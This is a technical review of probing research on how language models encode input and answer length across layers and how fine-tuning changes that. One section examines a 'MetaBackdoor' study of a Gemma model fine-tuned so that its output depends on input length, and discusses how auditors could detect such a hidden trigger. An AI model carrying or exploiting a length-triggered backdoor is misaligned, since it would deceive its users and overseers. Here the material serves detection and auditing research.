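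The second probe's estimate can rise, unlike a countdown. In GSM8K answers from Qwen3-4B, it rose by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", which often marks the start of a self-correction. At comparable positions elsewhere, it fell by 0.7. The model's activations might encode that more work lies ahead. But "Wait" tends to come before long stretches of text, so the probe could have learned to add about 70 tokens whenever it detects that word. Merzouk and colleagues matched the comparison tokens by position and by the probe's error on the answer, but not by the token itself, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations. The test also used only 55 occurrences of "Wait", all in answers where the probe was unusually inaccurate.

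### What carries over to other questions

A probe that reads a general representation of length should also work on questions unlike those in its training set. Merzouk and colleagues tested this by comparing each transferred probe with a constant guess tuned to the new data set. Probes trained on real questions did better than that guess in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on the counting tasks did so in only two of 28, both when trained on counting up and tested on counting down. In the counting tasks, n determines the length of the answer, so a probe can do well by reading n, which doesn't help with a maths problem.

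The comparison is demanding because the constant guess uses the typical length in the new data set, and the probe was not trained on that data. A probe could rank the answers correctly by length and still do worse than the constant guess because all its predictions are 100 tokens too high. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* when they predicted the length of answers to general chat prompts in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a second set of prompts, the predictions became less accurate but still correlated strongly with the true lengths.

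Their probes were small networks with one hidden layer, so a linear probe might do worse. They also added examples made by cutting answers off before the end and recomputing the labels. If the tests included these examples, part of the correlation may come from recognising that an answer is nearly finished.

### Why the layer profiles differ

Two further studies trained linear probes layer by layer. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They predicted the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state just before the reasoning starts, with correlations above 0.8. *LARFT* predicted the length of a response once from its first token and once from its last.

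| Study | What the probe predicts | Layer profile |
|---|---|---|
| *LARFT* | Length already written | High from layer 2 of 28 onwards |
| *LARFT* | Length of the coming response | Near zero at first, sharp rise around layer 10 of 28 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Remaining length | Improves through the middle third, then level |
| Sheng and colleagues | Number of reasoning tokens | Improves with depth |
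| Dong and colleagues | Length of the coming answer | Peaks in the middle, fades partly at the end |

The two rows from *LARFT* give the most direct contrast because they come from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same responses. However, they are based on only 100 prompts, and each prompt asks for a particular length, so the probe on the first token may be reading the requested length rather than one the model has computed.

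The early and late starts make sense given what the model has to compute. The causal mask supplies position from the first layer. To count characters, the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens, which are readable from their input vectors, and this takes a layer or two of attention. To estimate how long an answer will be, the model first has to interpret the question, which takes more layers.

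The difference in the late layers probably depends on which information helps predict the next token. The comparisons of training tasks suggested that input position is of little use near the output of a model that predicts words. The length of an answer can matter there because it affects how the answer opens and when it ends. In Haiku, the number of characters remaining can still be read at 90% of the network's depth, where it helps determine the next token.

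The two counting tasks hint at the same conclusion. In both, n fixes the length of the answer, but the error of the probe at the end of Llama's prompt was 5.3 tokens when the model was about to count down and 29.7 when it was about to count up. Olmo and Mistral showed the same pattern. A model that counts down from n has to write n first, so the hidden state must already carry that number to the output, whereas a model that counts up starts with 0 whatever n is. This difference may explain the gap in error, but that is only a conjecture. The errors also aren't true held-out scores, because the training and test sets contain the same 301 prompts.

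The claim that late layers discard length is therefore too broad, because it fits input position much better than answer length. The evidence on answer length is mixed, since Dong and colleagues found a partial decline. Their probes could fit non-linear patterns, so the signal becoming non-linear can't fully explain the decline. They probed different models and prompts from Merzouk and colleagues, whose layer profile covers only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and includes every token of the answer.

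*LARFT*'s steady score for the length already written isn't strong evidence against a late loss of position either. The score is a correlation over responses to prompts that asked for 128 to 512 words. If the lengths are evenly spread over that range, a drop from 0.99 to 0.95 would more than double the typical error, from 16 words to 35.

### A plan or a good guess?

A probe can predict answer length well without detecting any plan for that length. Suppose half the prompts ask for a fact and get answers of about 20 tokens, with a standard deviation of 10, and the other half ask for an essay and get about 400, with a standard deviation of 100. If a probe only distinguished the two kinds of prompt, its predictions would have a correlation of 0.94 with answer length, but it couldn't predict which of two essays would be longer.

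This problem affects Sheng and colleagues' result. Their maths problems come in five levels of difficulty, and harder problems get longer reasoning, so a probe for difficulty would also predict length. They did not report a baseline that uses only the text or the difficulty level. Merzouk and colleagues did have a text-only baseline, and the probe beat it by 8 tokens, so the hidden state must make available some information that word counts miss. That information could be a planned length, but it could equally be the difficulty of the problem, which word counts capture poorly.

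Asking a model how long its answer will be doesn't show how it encodes that length. Dong and colleagues had models estimate the length of their own answers before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better. Probes predicted the lengths far better, which suggests that the hidden states contain information missing from the models' estimates, but doesn't show that this information is a plan.

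The hidden state at the end of the prompt can't determine an answer's exact length, because it is the same for every answer the model might sample. In reasoning models, even the first sampled word can change the length considerably. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, took reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only that word with "To", and left the next 199 tokens unchanged. In the smallest of their three models, the remaining reasoning on GSM8K problems shrank from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the reasoning did not get shorter simply because the edit broke it. A probe at the end of the prompt might still predict length partly by detecting which opening word is likely.

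Steering experiments test whether changing the signal changes the answer. Sheng and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states for harder problems and those for the easiest ones. Subtracting this vector from the hidden states shortened the reasoning and raised the logit of the token that ends it. But the vector came from differences in problem difficulty, so the model may have treated the problem as easier rather than followed a shorter plan.

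Merzouk and colleagues took the weights of the probe itself for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and added a multiple of them to the residual stream at every token. At layer 24, this changed the average length of GSM8K answers from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and size of the multiple. Earlier layers gave erratic results. At layer 8, a moderate push towards longer answers made them shorter, and at layer 16 the same push made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token limit.

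Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of multiples after seeing the results for all three layers. They did not check whether the answers were still correct, and they did not try random directions, which might also have changed the length. The experiment shows that pushing the model along this direction can change the length of its answers, but not that the model normally relies on the direction.

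Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a stricter standard for planning a particular word. The model must represent the word in advance, and suppressing that representation must remove the word from the output and change both the next token and some of the tokens between it and the word. A successful probe can show only that the model meets the first condition.

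*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can predict a model's output from a hidden state that the model barely relies on. Ma and Rui had models complete rhyming couplets and trained linear probes at the end of the first line to predict the last word of the second. The probes did well in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at that line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Merzouk and colleagues did not run a comparable test for answer length, and they leave open whether the model uses the estimate their probes find.

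## What does ordinary fine-tuning do to length and position in the late layers?

In BERT, fine-tuning on a task that doesn't require sentence length makes length slightly harder to read from the last layer. Experiments on other properties suggest that longer fine-tuning causes larger losses, mostly in the upper half of the network. This evidence is dated because it comes from studies of BERT and its close relatives published between 2020 and 2022. The closest experiments on current decoders found little change, but none of them addressed the same question.

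### Sentence length in BERT

Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, fine-tuned BERT to predict a writer's native language from a single English sentence. They made ten versions of the task, each using sentences by Italian speakers and speakers of one other language. Before and after fine-tuning, they trained linear probes on the hidden state of BERT's start marker to predict 68 properties of about 24,000 other sentences, including their length. They scored the probes by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the sentences in the right order and 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the right one.

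The table shows how far this correlation fell at the last layer. Word variety is the number of different words in a sentence divided by its total number of words.

| Other native language | Accuracy on the task | Loss for sentence length | Loss for word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 85.7% | 0.018 | 0.075 |
| Telugu | 85.2% | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| Hindi | 84.8% | 0.021 | 0.077 |
| Japanese | 84.2% | 0.019 | 0.076 |
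| Chinese | 82.8% | 0.015 | 0.063 |
| Turkish | 79.3% | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| Arabic | 76.4% | 0.027 | 0.13 |
| German | 72.8% | 0.026 | 0.10 |
| French | 72.5% | 0.022 | 0.099 |
| Spanish | 70.0% | 0.052 | 0.20 |

The score for length fell slightly in all ten versions, by 0.023 on average. If the correlation was 0.90 before fine-tuning, for example, a fall of 0.023 would increase the typical error by about 10%, and the fall of 0.052 for Spanish would increase it by about 22%. The score for word variety fell four times as much on average. Scores for properties that tend to grow with sentence length, such as the depth of the grammatical tree, fell about as much as the score for length.

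The ten results are not independent, because every version starts from the same BERT model and uses the same Italian essays. Miaschi and colleagues mark only four of the ten losses for length as statistically significant. However, their test is a poor guide to which losses matter, because the loss of 0.018 for length in the Korean version counts as significant and the loss of 0.20 for word variety in the Spanish version does not.

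Length may also have been somewhat useful for the task. The sentences that the fine-tuned models classified correctly were on average 3 to 9 tokens longer than those they misclassified, probably because longer sentences contain more clues to the writer's native language. Fine-tuning on a task unrelated to length might cause a larger loss of length information.

It is unclear in which layers the length signal weakened, because Miaschi and colleagues show the layer profile after fine-tuning only as an average over all 68 properties. That average fell most in the higher layers, but length is only one of those properties.

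The other tokens may have kept more of the signal than these scores suggest, because the scores come from the start marker. BERT's classification layer normally takes this marker's hidden state as its input, so fine-tuning acts on it more directly than on the other tokens. In Mohebbi and colleagues' profiles, length was already harder to read from the marker than from the other tokens before any fine-tuning.

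### Word order can become easier or harder to read

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on four tasks. They trained logistic probes on every layer before and after fine-tuning. One probe detects sentences in which two neighbouring words have been swapped, another detects sentences whose two clauses are in reverse order, and a third detects sentences containing a word that doesn't fit the meaning.

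None of these probes measures length. Swapping words or clauses leaves the number of words unchanged, so a probe that could read only length would do no better than guessing. Detecting a swap doesn't require absolute position either, since two words in the wrong order look odd wherever they appear in the text.

The next table shows the change in accuracy for the swapped-words probe, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12. The grammar task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the sentiment task is to judge whether a film review is positive.

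| Model | Grammar task, start marker | Grammar task, average of tokens | Sentiment task, start marker | Sentiment task, average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Whether probe accuracy rises or falls after fine-tuning depends on the task. Word order often decides whether a sentence is grammatical, while a few strongly positive or negative words can reveal the sentiment of a review. Fine-tuning on questions about a paragraph also lowered accuracy, by 1.5 to 4.3 points. In layers 0 to 6, the average change never exceeded 2.4 points for any combination of model, task and probe.

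Fine-tuning on the grammar task produced much smaller gains for the average of the tokens than for the start marker. Mosbach and colleagues examined RoBERTa's attention weights to find out why. After fine-tuning, the start marker spread its attention over more tokens in the last three layers. Part of the start marker's gain may therefore come from information that was already present at other tokens and reached it through attention.

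The same could happen with length. A study that probes only the start marker could find a stronger length signal after fine-tuning even if the text as a whole had no more length information than before. It could also find a weaker signal because the marker now attends to different tokens.

### Longer fine-tuning causes larger changes

Fine-tuning datasets vary greatly in size, which makes it hard to compare the effects of different tasks. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT on five tasks, using either all the training examples or a sample of 1,000, 2,500 or 7,000. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on the last layer detected swapped words with 83.2% accuracy. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed this accuracy, in percentage points.

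| Task | Full training set | 1,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 7,000 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (news) | 3,600 | −2.3 | −3.5 | – | −3.9 |
| Grammar | 8,500 | +4.9 | +5.6 | +6.1 | +6.2 |
| Sentiment | 67,000 | −3.2 | −3.4 | −4.9 | −5.8 |
| Same meaning (questions) | 364,000 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −5.7 | −29.1 |
| Logical inference | 393,000 | −3.1 | −6.4 | −8.8 | −19.5 |

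Fine-tuning on all the question pairs reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.1%, barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs reduced it by only 5.7 points. In the model trained on all the pairs, accuracy rose by 1.9 points at layer 2 but fell by 12.6 at layer 7 and 27.0 at layer 11.

Training on a larger dataset gives a model more varied examples and more weight updates. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained models for one pass through each of the two largest datasets, then trained others on only 7,000 or 2,500 examples for the same number of updates. For the question pairs, this meant repeating the 2,500 examples about 146 times. In every layer they tested, accuracy for swapped words was within 3 points of the accuracy for the model trained on the full dataset. The number of updates therefore explains most of the effect of dataset size.

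The effect of further updates varies by task. The last layer had lost 10.0 points after one pass through the question pairs and 29.1 after up to five. For logical inference, most of the loss came in the first pass: the layer had lost 17.4 points after one pass and 19.5 after up to five.

The task also matters more than Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest when they conclude that fine-tuning on equal amounts of data has similar effects regardless of the task. With 7,000 examples each, fine-tuning on the grammar task raised accuracy by 6.1 points, while fine-tuning on logical inference lowered it by 8.8. The task seems to determine whether accuracy rises or falls, and the number of updates seems to affect mainly how much it changes.

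They also fine-tuned models on several tasks in succession. When the two datasets were similar in size, as with grammar and sentiment, the probe scores came to resemble those of a model fine-tuned only on the last task. But a model fine-tuned on the question pairs did not regain the ability to detect swapped words when it was then fine-tuned on the news pairs, a dataset about a hundred times smaller.

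These results suggest that Miaschi and colleagues might have found a larger loss of length information with more training, since each of their models had only about 13,500 training sentences. But Mehrafarin and colleagues did not probe for length, which may be more robust than word order.

Two other studies from 2020 support the finding that the early layers change little. In *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2020) checked, without training a probe, whether related words, such as a pronoun and the name it refers to, had more similar hidden states than unrelated words. After fine-tuning on a dataset with about 307,000 training examples, the first five layers gave almost the same results as before. In the later layers, the model became better at skills the task required, but its ability to match synonyms and abbreviations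 hardly changed.

*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied BERT's original word-prediction head to every layer and measured how many input words it could recover. Fine-tuning changed the result only in the last few layers.

### Why the late layers change most

The late layers could change most because the new task requires it, or because training updates them more strongly. Fine-tuning computes an error at the output and passes it back through the network as a gradient, which determines how each weight changes. If the gradients are larger near the output, the late layers will change more even if the task doesn't require it.

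Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned 15 models in 240 runs and compared their hidden states for 290 texts before and after each run. The main measure was Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after rotating one set of vectors to match the other as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 for sets that match perfectly to about 1.41 for unrelated ones. Billa measured it at seven depths and fitted a straight line to distance against depth. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training, meaning that the hidden states changed more towards the output.

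For the control, he rescaled the updates so that every layer changed by the same proportion at each step:

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

Here W is a layer's weights, ΔW is their change in one step, and the double bars mean overall size. The table gives the slopes for models that kept training on their original kind of task, predicting masked words for BERT and next words for the others.

| Model | Slope with ordinary training | Slope with equal steps |
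|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

Unequal updates could explain the whole pattern in Pythia-160m, but they can't explain the pattern in BERT, OPT and GPT-2, whose slopes stayed about the same or became steeper. Billa suggests that layer design matters. In Pythia and CodeGen, the attention and feed-forward blocks process the same vector in parallel, while in the other three models, the feed-forward block processes the result of the attention block.

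This difference didn't hold in larger models. With equal steps, the slope was 0.099 for OPT-1.3B and 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B. By these figures the order of the two designs reversed, though Billa describes the gap between them as narrowing.

Results differed when decoders were trained to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. The slopes in the four small decoders ranged from 0.33 to 0.85 with ordinary training, but all four were zero or negative with equal steps. Unequal updates therefore seem to explain much more of the pattern for this task. But the early layers receive almost no gradient from this task, so the equal-step control may mainly have amplified noise there.

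A positive slope with equal steps doesn't prove that the task requires changes in the late layers. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a change in the first layer affects every later hidden state. Even if all layers change by the same proportion, the differences can accumulate towards the output. The slopes for continued training show that late changes don't require a new kind of task. A new task usually made the slope steeper, though, and in eight of the nine smaller models the slope tended to rise with the difference between the new training objective and the original one.

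The last layer's share of the change also varies widely between models. By a second similarity measure, it was 41% in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m and 98% in GPT-2. Part of GPT-2's high share could be an artefact if the last set of vectors had already passed through the final normalisation.

We can't tell what fine-tuning does to length from how much the hidden states change. Length may occupy only a few of several hundred directions, so it could disappear without much effect on the overall distance between the old and new states, or survive a large change in the other directions. If fine-tuning only rotated the states, the Procrustes distance would be zero and a refitted probe could still read length, but a probe transferred from the original model might fail.

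### What is known about current decoders

No published study appears to have used linear probes to read input length from a decoder before and after fine-tuning on a task that doesn't require length. The results from BERT may not carry over to decoders, because fine-tuning BERT for classification replaces its word-prediction head with a new output layer, while a decoder trained on example answers still predicts the next token. Billa's results suggest that such training would change the late layers less, but he did not test instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, or reinforcement learning.

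The closest comparison comes from Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-Chat to summarise sentences and trained probes to predict how many tokens of the summary the model had written. One prompt didn't mention length, another gave the number of tokens to remove, and a third gave that number and the lengths of the original sentence and the summary. The table shows the probes' R² at the last layer.

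| Prompt | Layer output, before | Layer output, after | Attention output, before | Attention output, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Tokens to remove | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| All three numbers | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The score for the layer output, the hidden state after the last layer, stayed the same or rose slightly. The score for the attention block's output fell for all three prompts, although Moon and colleagues write that fine-tuning improved R² regardless of the prompt. Because of the residual stream, the hidden state can keep the count even if the last attention block contributes less of it.

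These figures don't show that ordinary fine-tuning preserves length information, because the fine-tuning data included prompts that specify a length, and keeping count would help the model follow them. The best single number in the second layer's attention output predicted the count with an R² of 0.11 before fine-tuning and 0.42 afterwards, even with the prompt that didn't mention length. The probes were two-layer networks, so a linear probe might show a different change.

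Each model also wrote its own summaries, so if fine-tuning changed how much the summaries vary in length, R² could change even if the hidden states encoded the count equally well. In *LARFT*, the score for the length already written stayed steady, but that result has a similar limitation, and the fine-tuned models had trained on requests for particular lengths.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines a different property, the carries in addition, in the open decoder Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. A carry is the 1 added to the next column when the digits in a column sum to 10 or more. Dalton trained linear probes for carries at all 32 layers of two versions of the model. The earlier version had learned from example answers. The final version had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers and from rewards for correct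 ones.

The table gives the accuracy for the carry into a column, averaged over all layers. Always guessing the more common answer would be right about 57% of the time.

| Where the probe reads the hidden state | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Two thirds of the way through the reasoning | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Digits of the answer | 66.9% | 63.0% |

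The 3.9-point difference at the answer digits was the largest for any carry probe, including those for the carry out of a column. The layer profiles were also similar, with no consistent drop in the late layers of the final version. But the comparison used only 116 test problems, so it could easily have missed a small change. Two thirds of the way through the reasoning, the earlier version's probe was no better than guessing, so there was no measurable signal to lose.

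Carries also differ from length in that they help a model add correctly. This model's later training included a good deal of mathematics and was therefore unlikely to remove them. Dalton also did not probe the model from before its first round of fine-tuning, so his results would not show any change from that round.

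## What happens when the fine-tuned task depends on length?

Fine-tuning on a task that depends on input length could lead a model to carry that information through to the last layer. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) published one test of this in *MetaBackdoor*, comparing two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-3-4B, a Google decoder with 34 layers. Length stayed fully readable in one copy and faded somewhat in the other. They conclude that fine-tuning preserved the signal, but this doesn't follow because they did not probe the original model.

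### The two layer profiles

One copy was an ordinary text classifier, and the other was a length-dependent model, whose output changed with the length of the input. At every layer, Wen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state to separate texts of at least 90 tokens from texts of at most 65. They used 100 texts of each kind and five-fold cross-validation.

In both copies, the probes easily recovered length in the early layers. In the ordinary classifier, the AUC then declined gradually to 0.90 at layer 34. In the length-dependent model, it was 1.0 at every layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifier loses information about length as it computes a category, while the other model has to carry that information to the output. This fits the earlier evidence that the last layer is more likely to drop position when the output head doesn't use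 it.

The choice of texts is unlikely to explain the gap. With 100 texts per class, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.023, so it lies more than four standard errors below 1.0. But the standard error does not measure how much the AUC would vary if Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model again, and they report no repeated runs.

An AUC of 0.90 also means that a probe can still read length fairly well. Prolonged training can in principle make a classifier give nearly the same vector to every text in a category, which would erase length and everything else that varies within the category. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of this collapse in BERT on two text datasets within the usual number of training steps. BERT is an encoder, so the result may not carry over to Gemma, but it is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning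 for classification removes all the information the task doesn't require.

### The missing original model

The drop to 0.90 could predate the fine-tuning. The original Gemma may already lose some length information in its late layers, as other models trained to predict words do. Running the same probe on the original model, with the same 200 texts and prompt, would show whether it does.

| Original model's AUC at layer 34 | Effect of ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of length-dependent fine-tuning |
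|---|---|---|
| About 1.0 | Weakened the signal | Preserved it |
| About 0.90 | Changed little | Strengthened it |
| Well below 0.90 | Strengthened it | Strengthened it more |

Only the first row matches the interpretation that Wen and colleagues give.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many times a token occurs in a prompt that repeats it. In Llama-3.2-3B, which apparently had no extra training as a classifier, R² was above 0.99 through the early and middle layers and 0.93 at the last. For a fixed range of counts, that makes the typical error at least 2.6 times as large at the last layer as in the early and middle layers. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, R² stayed above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. Since even two models from the same family can differ, Gemma's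 baseline has to be measured in Gemma.

*LARFT* probes an original model, the released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two versions of it trained to write answers of a requested length. One of these was also trained to count the words in its own answers. It had the highest overall score for the length already written, but the paper mentions no late drop in the original either. If Gemma behaves like Qwen, the first row of the table is the right one, although these scores might not show a loss of precision.

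### Length or the answer?

A probe on the late layers of the length-dependent model may be detecting the model's answer. The output head scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, after the final normalisation. A linear probe can use the same weights to compute the score for any answer, so if the answer depends on length, the probe can predict length from the answer alone. A high AUC at the last layer is therefore almost guaranteed, and it adds little to the fact that the output depends on length.

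The AUC would depend on how closely the answer follows length. Suppose a model gives one particular answer to every long text and to a quarter of the short ones. A probe that could read only the answer would rank the long text higher in 75% of pairs and tie in the other 25%, for an AUC of 0.75 + 0.25/2 = 0.875. But a hidden state also reflects the probability the model assigns to that answer. If this probability is higher for long texts than for the short texts that also receive the answer, a probe could reach an AUC of 1.0 without any separate record of length.

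The answer can also be readable well before the last layer. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) asked Gemma-3-4B, without further fine-tuning, to judge whether statements were coherent, and probed the last token of the prompt. Probes trained to predict the model's judgement did little better than guessing through much of the early network, then improved abruptly and peaked at layer 17, with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 (the average of the accuracies for the two classes). This estimate is uncertain, because the model called only 12 of the 85 statements coherent and scores on the five folds ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. Still, the result suggests how probes on the length-dependent model could have an AUC of 1.0 at every layer. They might rely on position in the early layers and increasingly on the answer from the middle of the network onwards.

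The simplest test is to train and score the probe only on texts that receive the same answer. In the example above, that would leave 100 long texts and 25 short ones. At an AUC of 0.90, the standard error would be about 0.028, not much larger than with the full set. The same test is needed for the ordinary classifier, because some categories may contain longer texts than others, and part of its 0.90 could come from recognising the category.

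Matching the answers doesn't match the strength of the model's preference for them. A method from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, can deal with this. It trains one probe on a baseline B alone and another on B together with the hidden state h, and takes the difference:

gain = score(B and h) − score(B alone)

Here B would be the model's scores for all the possible answers. A clear gain, rather than one near zero, would mean that a linear probe can get information about length from the hidden state that it can't get from the answer scores.

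The correction can change the shape of a layer profile. When Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa for parts of speech, the ordinary scores declined in the later layers. When they used the input vectors as the baseline, they found that only the information already available from those vectors had faded, while the rest lasted much deeper into the network. The correction could have the opposite effect on a length profile, turning a flat line at 1.0 into a late decline.

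### How precise is the late signal?

Neither class includes texts of 66 to 89 tokens, so the closest texts from opposite classes differ by 25 tokens. The table uses the earlier formula for normally distributed noise to show how much precision can go undetected with a gap that wide.

| Noise in the length signal | AUC, 65 against 90 tokens | AUC, 85 against 95 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
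| 6 tokens | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 14 tokens | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The length-dependent model's noise could rise from 2 tokens in the early layers to 6 in the late ones, a loss of two thirds of its precision, and its profile would still be flat. The ordinary classifier's score of 0.90 would correspond to about 14 tokens of noise if every text had either 65 or 90 tokens, and to about 28 if typical long and short texts differed by 50 tokens. Its early layers might have had 2 tokens of noise or 6, so we don't know how much precision it lost either.

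Finer labels would also show what kind of signal survives. A model whose output depends on length may keep a graded estimate of it, or it may keep only a yes-or-no signal for whether the text is long. Both would give an AUC of 1.0 in this experiment. To distinguish them, a researcher could train a regression on texts of every length from, for example, 40 to 140 tokens, then test it within the long texts alone. Only a graded estimate would still separate 95 tokens from 140. It would be misleading to call a yes-or-no signal preserved length information, since the model would have replaced length with a category.

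### The embedding layer

Wen and colleagues attribute the high early scores to position information already encoded in the embedding layer and the first attention blocks. But Gemma-3 uses RoPE, as Huber and colleagues note, so a probe on its embedding layer should do no better than guessing if every prompt ends in the same token. Lee's coherence probes behaved as expected, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 at the embedding layer and 0.79 at layer 18.

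The early scores don't need an embedding signal anyway, because the causal mask can supply position from the first attention layer.

Wen and colleagues give no separate score for the embedding layer. If their "all layers" starts with the output of the first attention layer, only the explanation is wrong. If it includes the embedding layer, an AUC of 1.0 there would suggest either that the prompts ended in different tokens or that the code read the wrong vectors, such as padding. A padding error would probably have affected both copies, so the ordinary classifier's fall to 0.90 is some evidence against it.

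There is a similar uncertainty about the last layer, because the hidden state labelled layer 34 may already have passed through the final normalisation. Normalisation removes differences in vector size, which are large in this model. In Lee's data, the main direction of variation at layer 12 held 92% of the total variance and nearly all of it was due to vector size. If the ordinary classifier encoded length partly through size, normalisation would lower its score at layer 34. Normalisation can't explain the whole decline, though, because the decline was gradual.

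### One run of each model

Fine-tuning is partly random because the training examples are shuffled. Two runs with the same data can end with different late layers, and a single pair of models doesn't show how much the runs vary. If the type of task had no effect on the late AUC, the length-dependent copy would still score higher in half of all such pairs.

A few repeated runs would make a coincidence unlikely. With three copies of each kind, the chance that all three length-dependent copies outscore all three ordinary ones is 1 in 20 if the task has no effect. With five of each, it is 1 in 252. The comparison should test all the copies on the same texts and use the narrow length gaps, where the scores have room to differ.

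### What an auditor could learn

If an auditor suspects a model of behaving differently on long inputs, finding that length is perfectly readable from its last layer is weak evidence. Many harmless models may give the same result, including those that need length for their task and those that never lost the information. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have an unwanted dependence on length. If all 10 score 1.0 at the last layer and so do a fifth of the rest, the probe flags 208 models, of which about one in twenty has the unwanted dependence.

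Length dependence can also arise without anyone intending it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. All five had length biases. An older model gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores, apparently because their developers had tried to remove the older bias. Fein and colleagues also computed a direction in the last layer that separates long correct answers from short correct answers to the same question. A probe could find such a direction in any of these models, but we couldn't tell from it whether anyone intended the length dependence.

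The probe needs a comparison to be useful. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model has trained on test questions, requires two controls: a probe trained on random labels, and the best classifier based on surface differences between the texts. The second control doesn't work for length, because counting the tokens gives a perfect score. The auditor has to compare the suspect model with other models instead, ideally the original and several ordinary fine-tuned copies. If the suspect model's late profile stands out from all of theirs, even among texts that receive the same answer, the auditor has reason to look further.

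Such a difference is still a correlation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model. An auditor can test the model more directly by changing the length of an input while keeping its meaning fixed and checking whether the output changes. Fein and colleagues did this with correct answers to school maths problems, comparing versions that averaged 171 and 477 words.

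Probes could help an auditor decide which lengths to try. If a regression on the late layers showed a sudden jump at some length where the original model has a smooth slope, the auditor could concentrate on inputs around that length. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would work only if the probe's texts resemble the inputs that trigger the behaviour. If a model responds to length only in one language or on one topic, the probe might show no jump on other texts.

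## When a late-layer probe fails, is the information gone?

When a late-layer probe fails, the length may still be encoded in another direction, in a non-linear form, or only at other tokens. To tell what happened within the probed vector, researchers can compare three probes on the fine-tuned model: a transferred probe (trained on the original model and left unchanged), a refitted linear probe, and a refitted non-linear probe (usually a small neural network).

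| What fine-tuning did to the signal | Transferred linear probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept it in the same direction | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moved it to another direction | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Re-encoded it non-linearly | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Left it unrecoverable by these probes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The comparison only makes sense if a linear probe did well on the original model at the same layer and token. A transferred probe often loses some accuracy, and a refitted one regains part of it.

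Most of the length studies used only refitted probes. Wen and colleagues trained new probes on each of their two models, so a change of direction can't explain why the ordinary classifier scored 0.90 at its last layer. Possible explanations include non-linear re-encoding, actual loss of the information, and growth in other content that masks an intact signal.

The choice of metric matters for transferred probes. Suppose a probe gives long texts a score of 2 and short ones −2, and fine-tuning adds 3 to every score. The scores become 5 and 1, so the AUC is still 1.0, but a threshold at zero now labels every text long. If half the texts are long, accuracy falls to 50% even though the direction hasn't changed.

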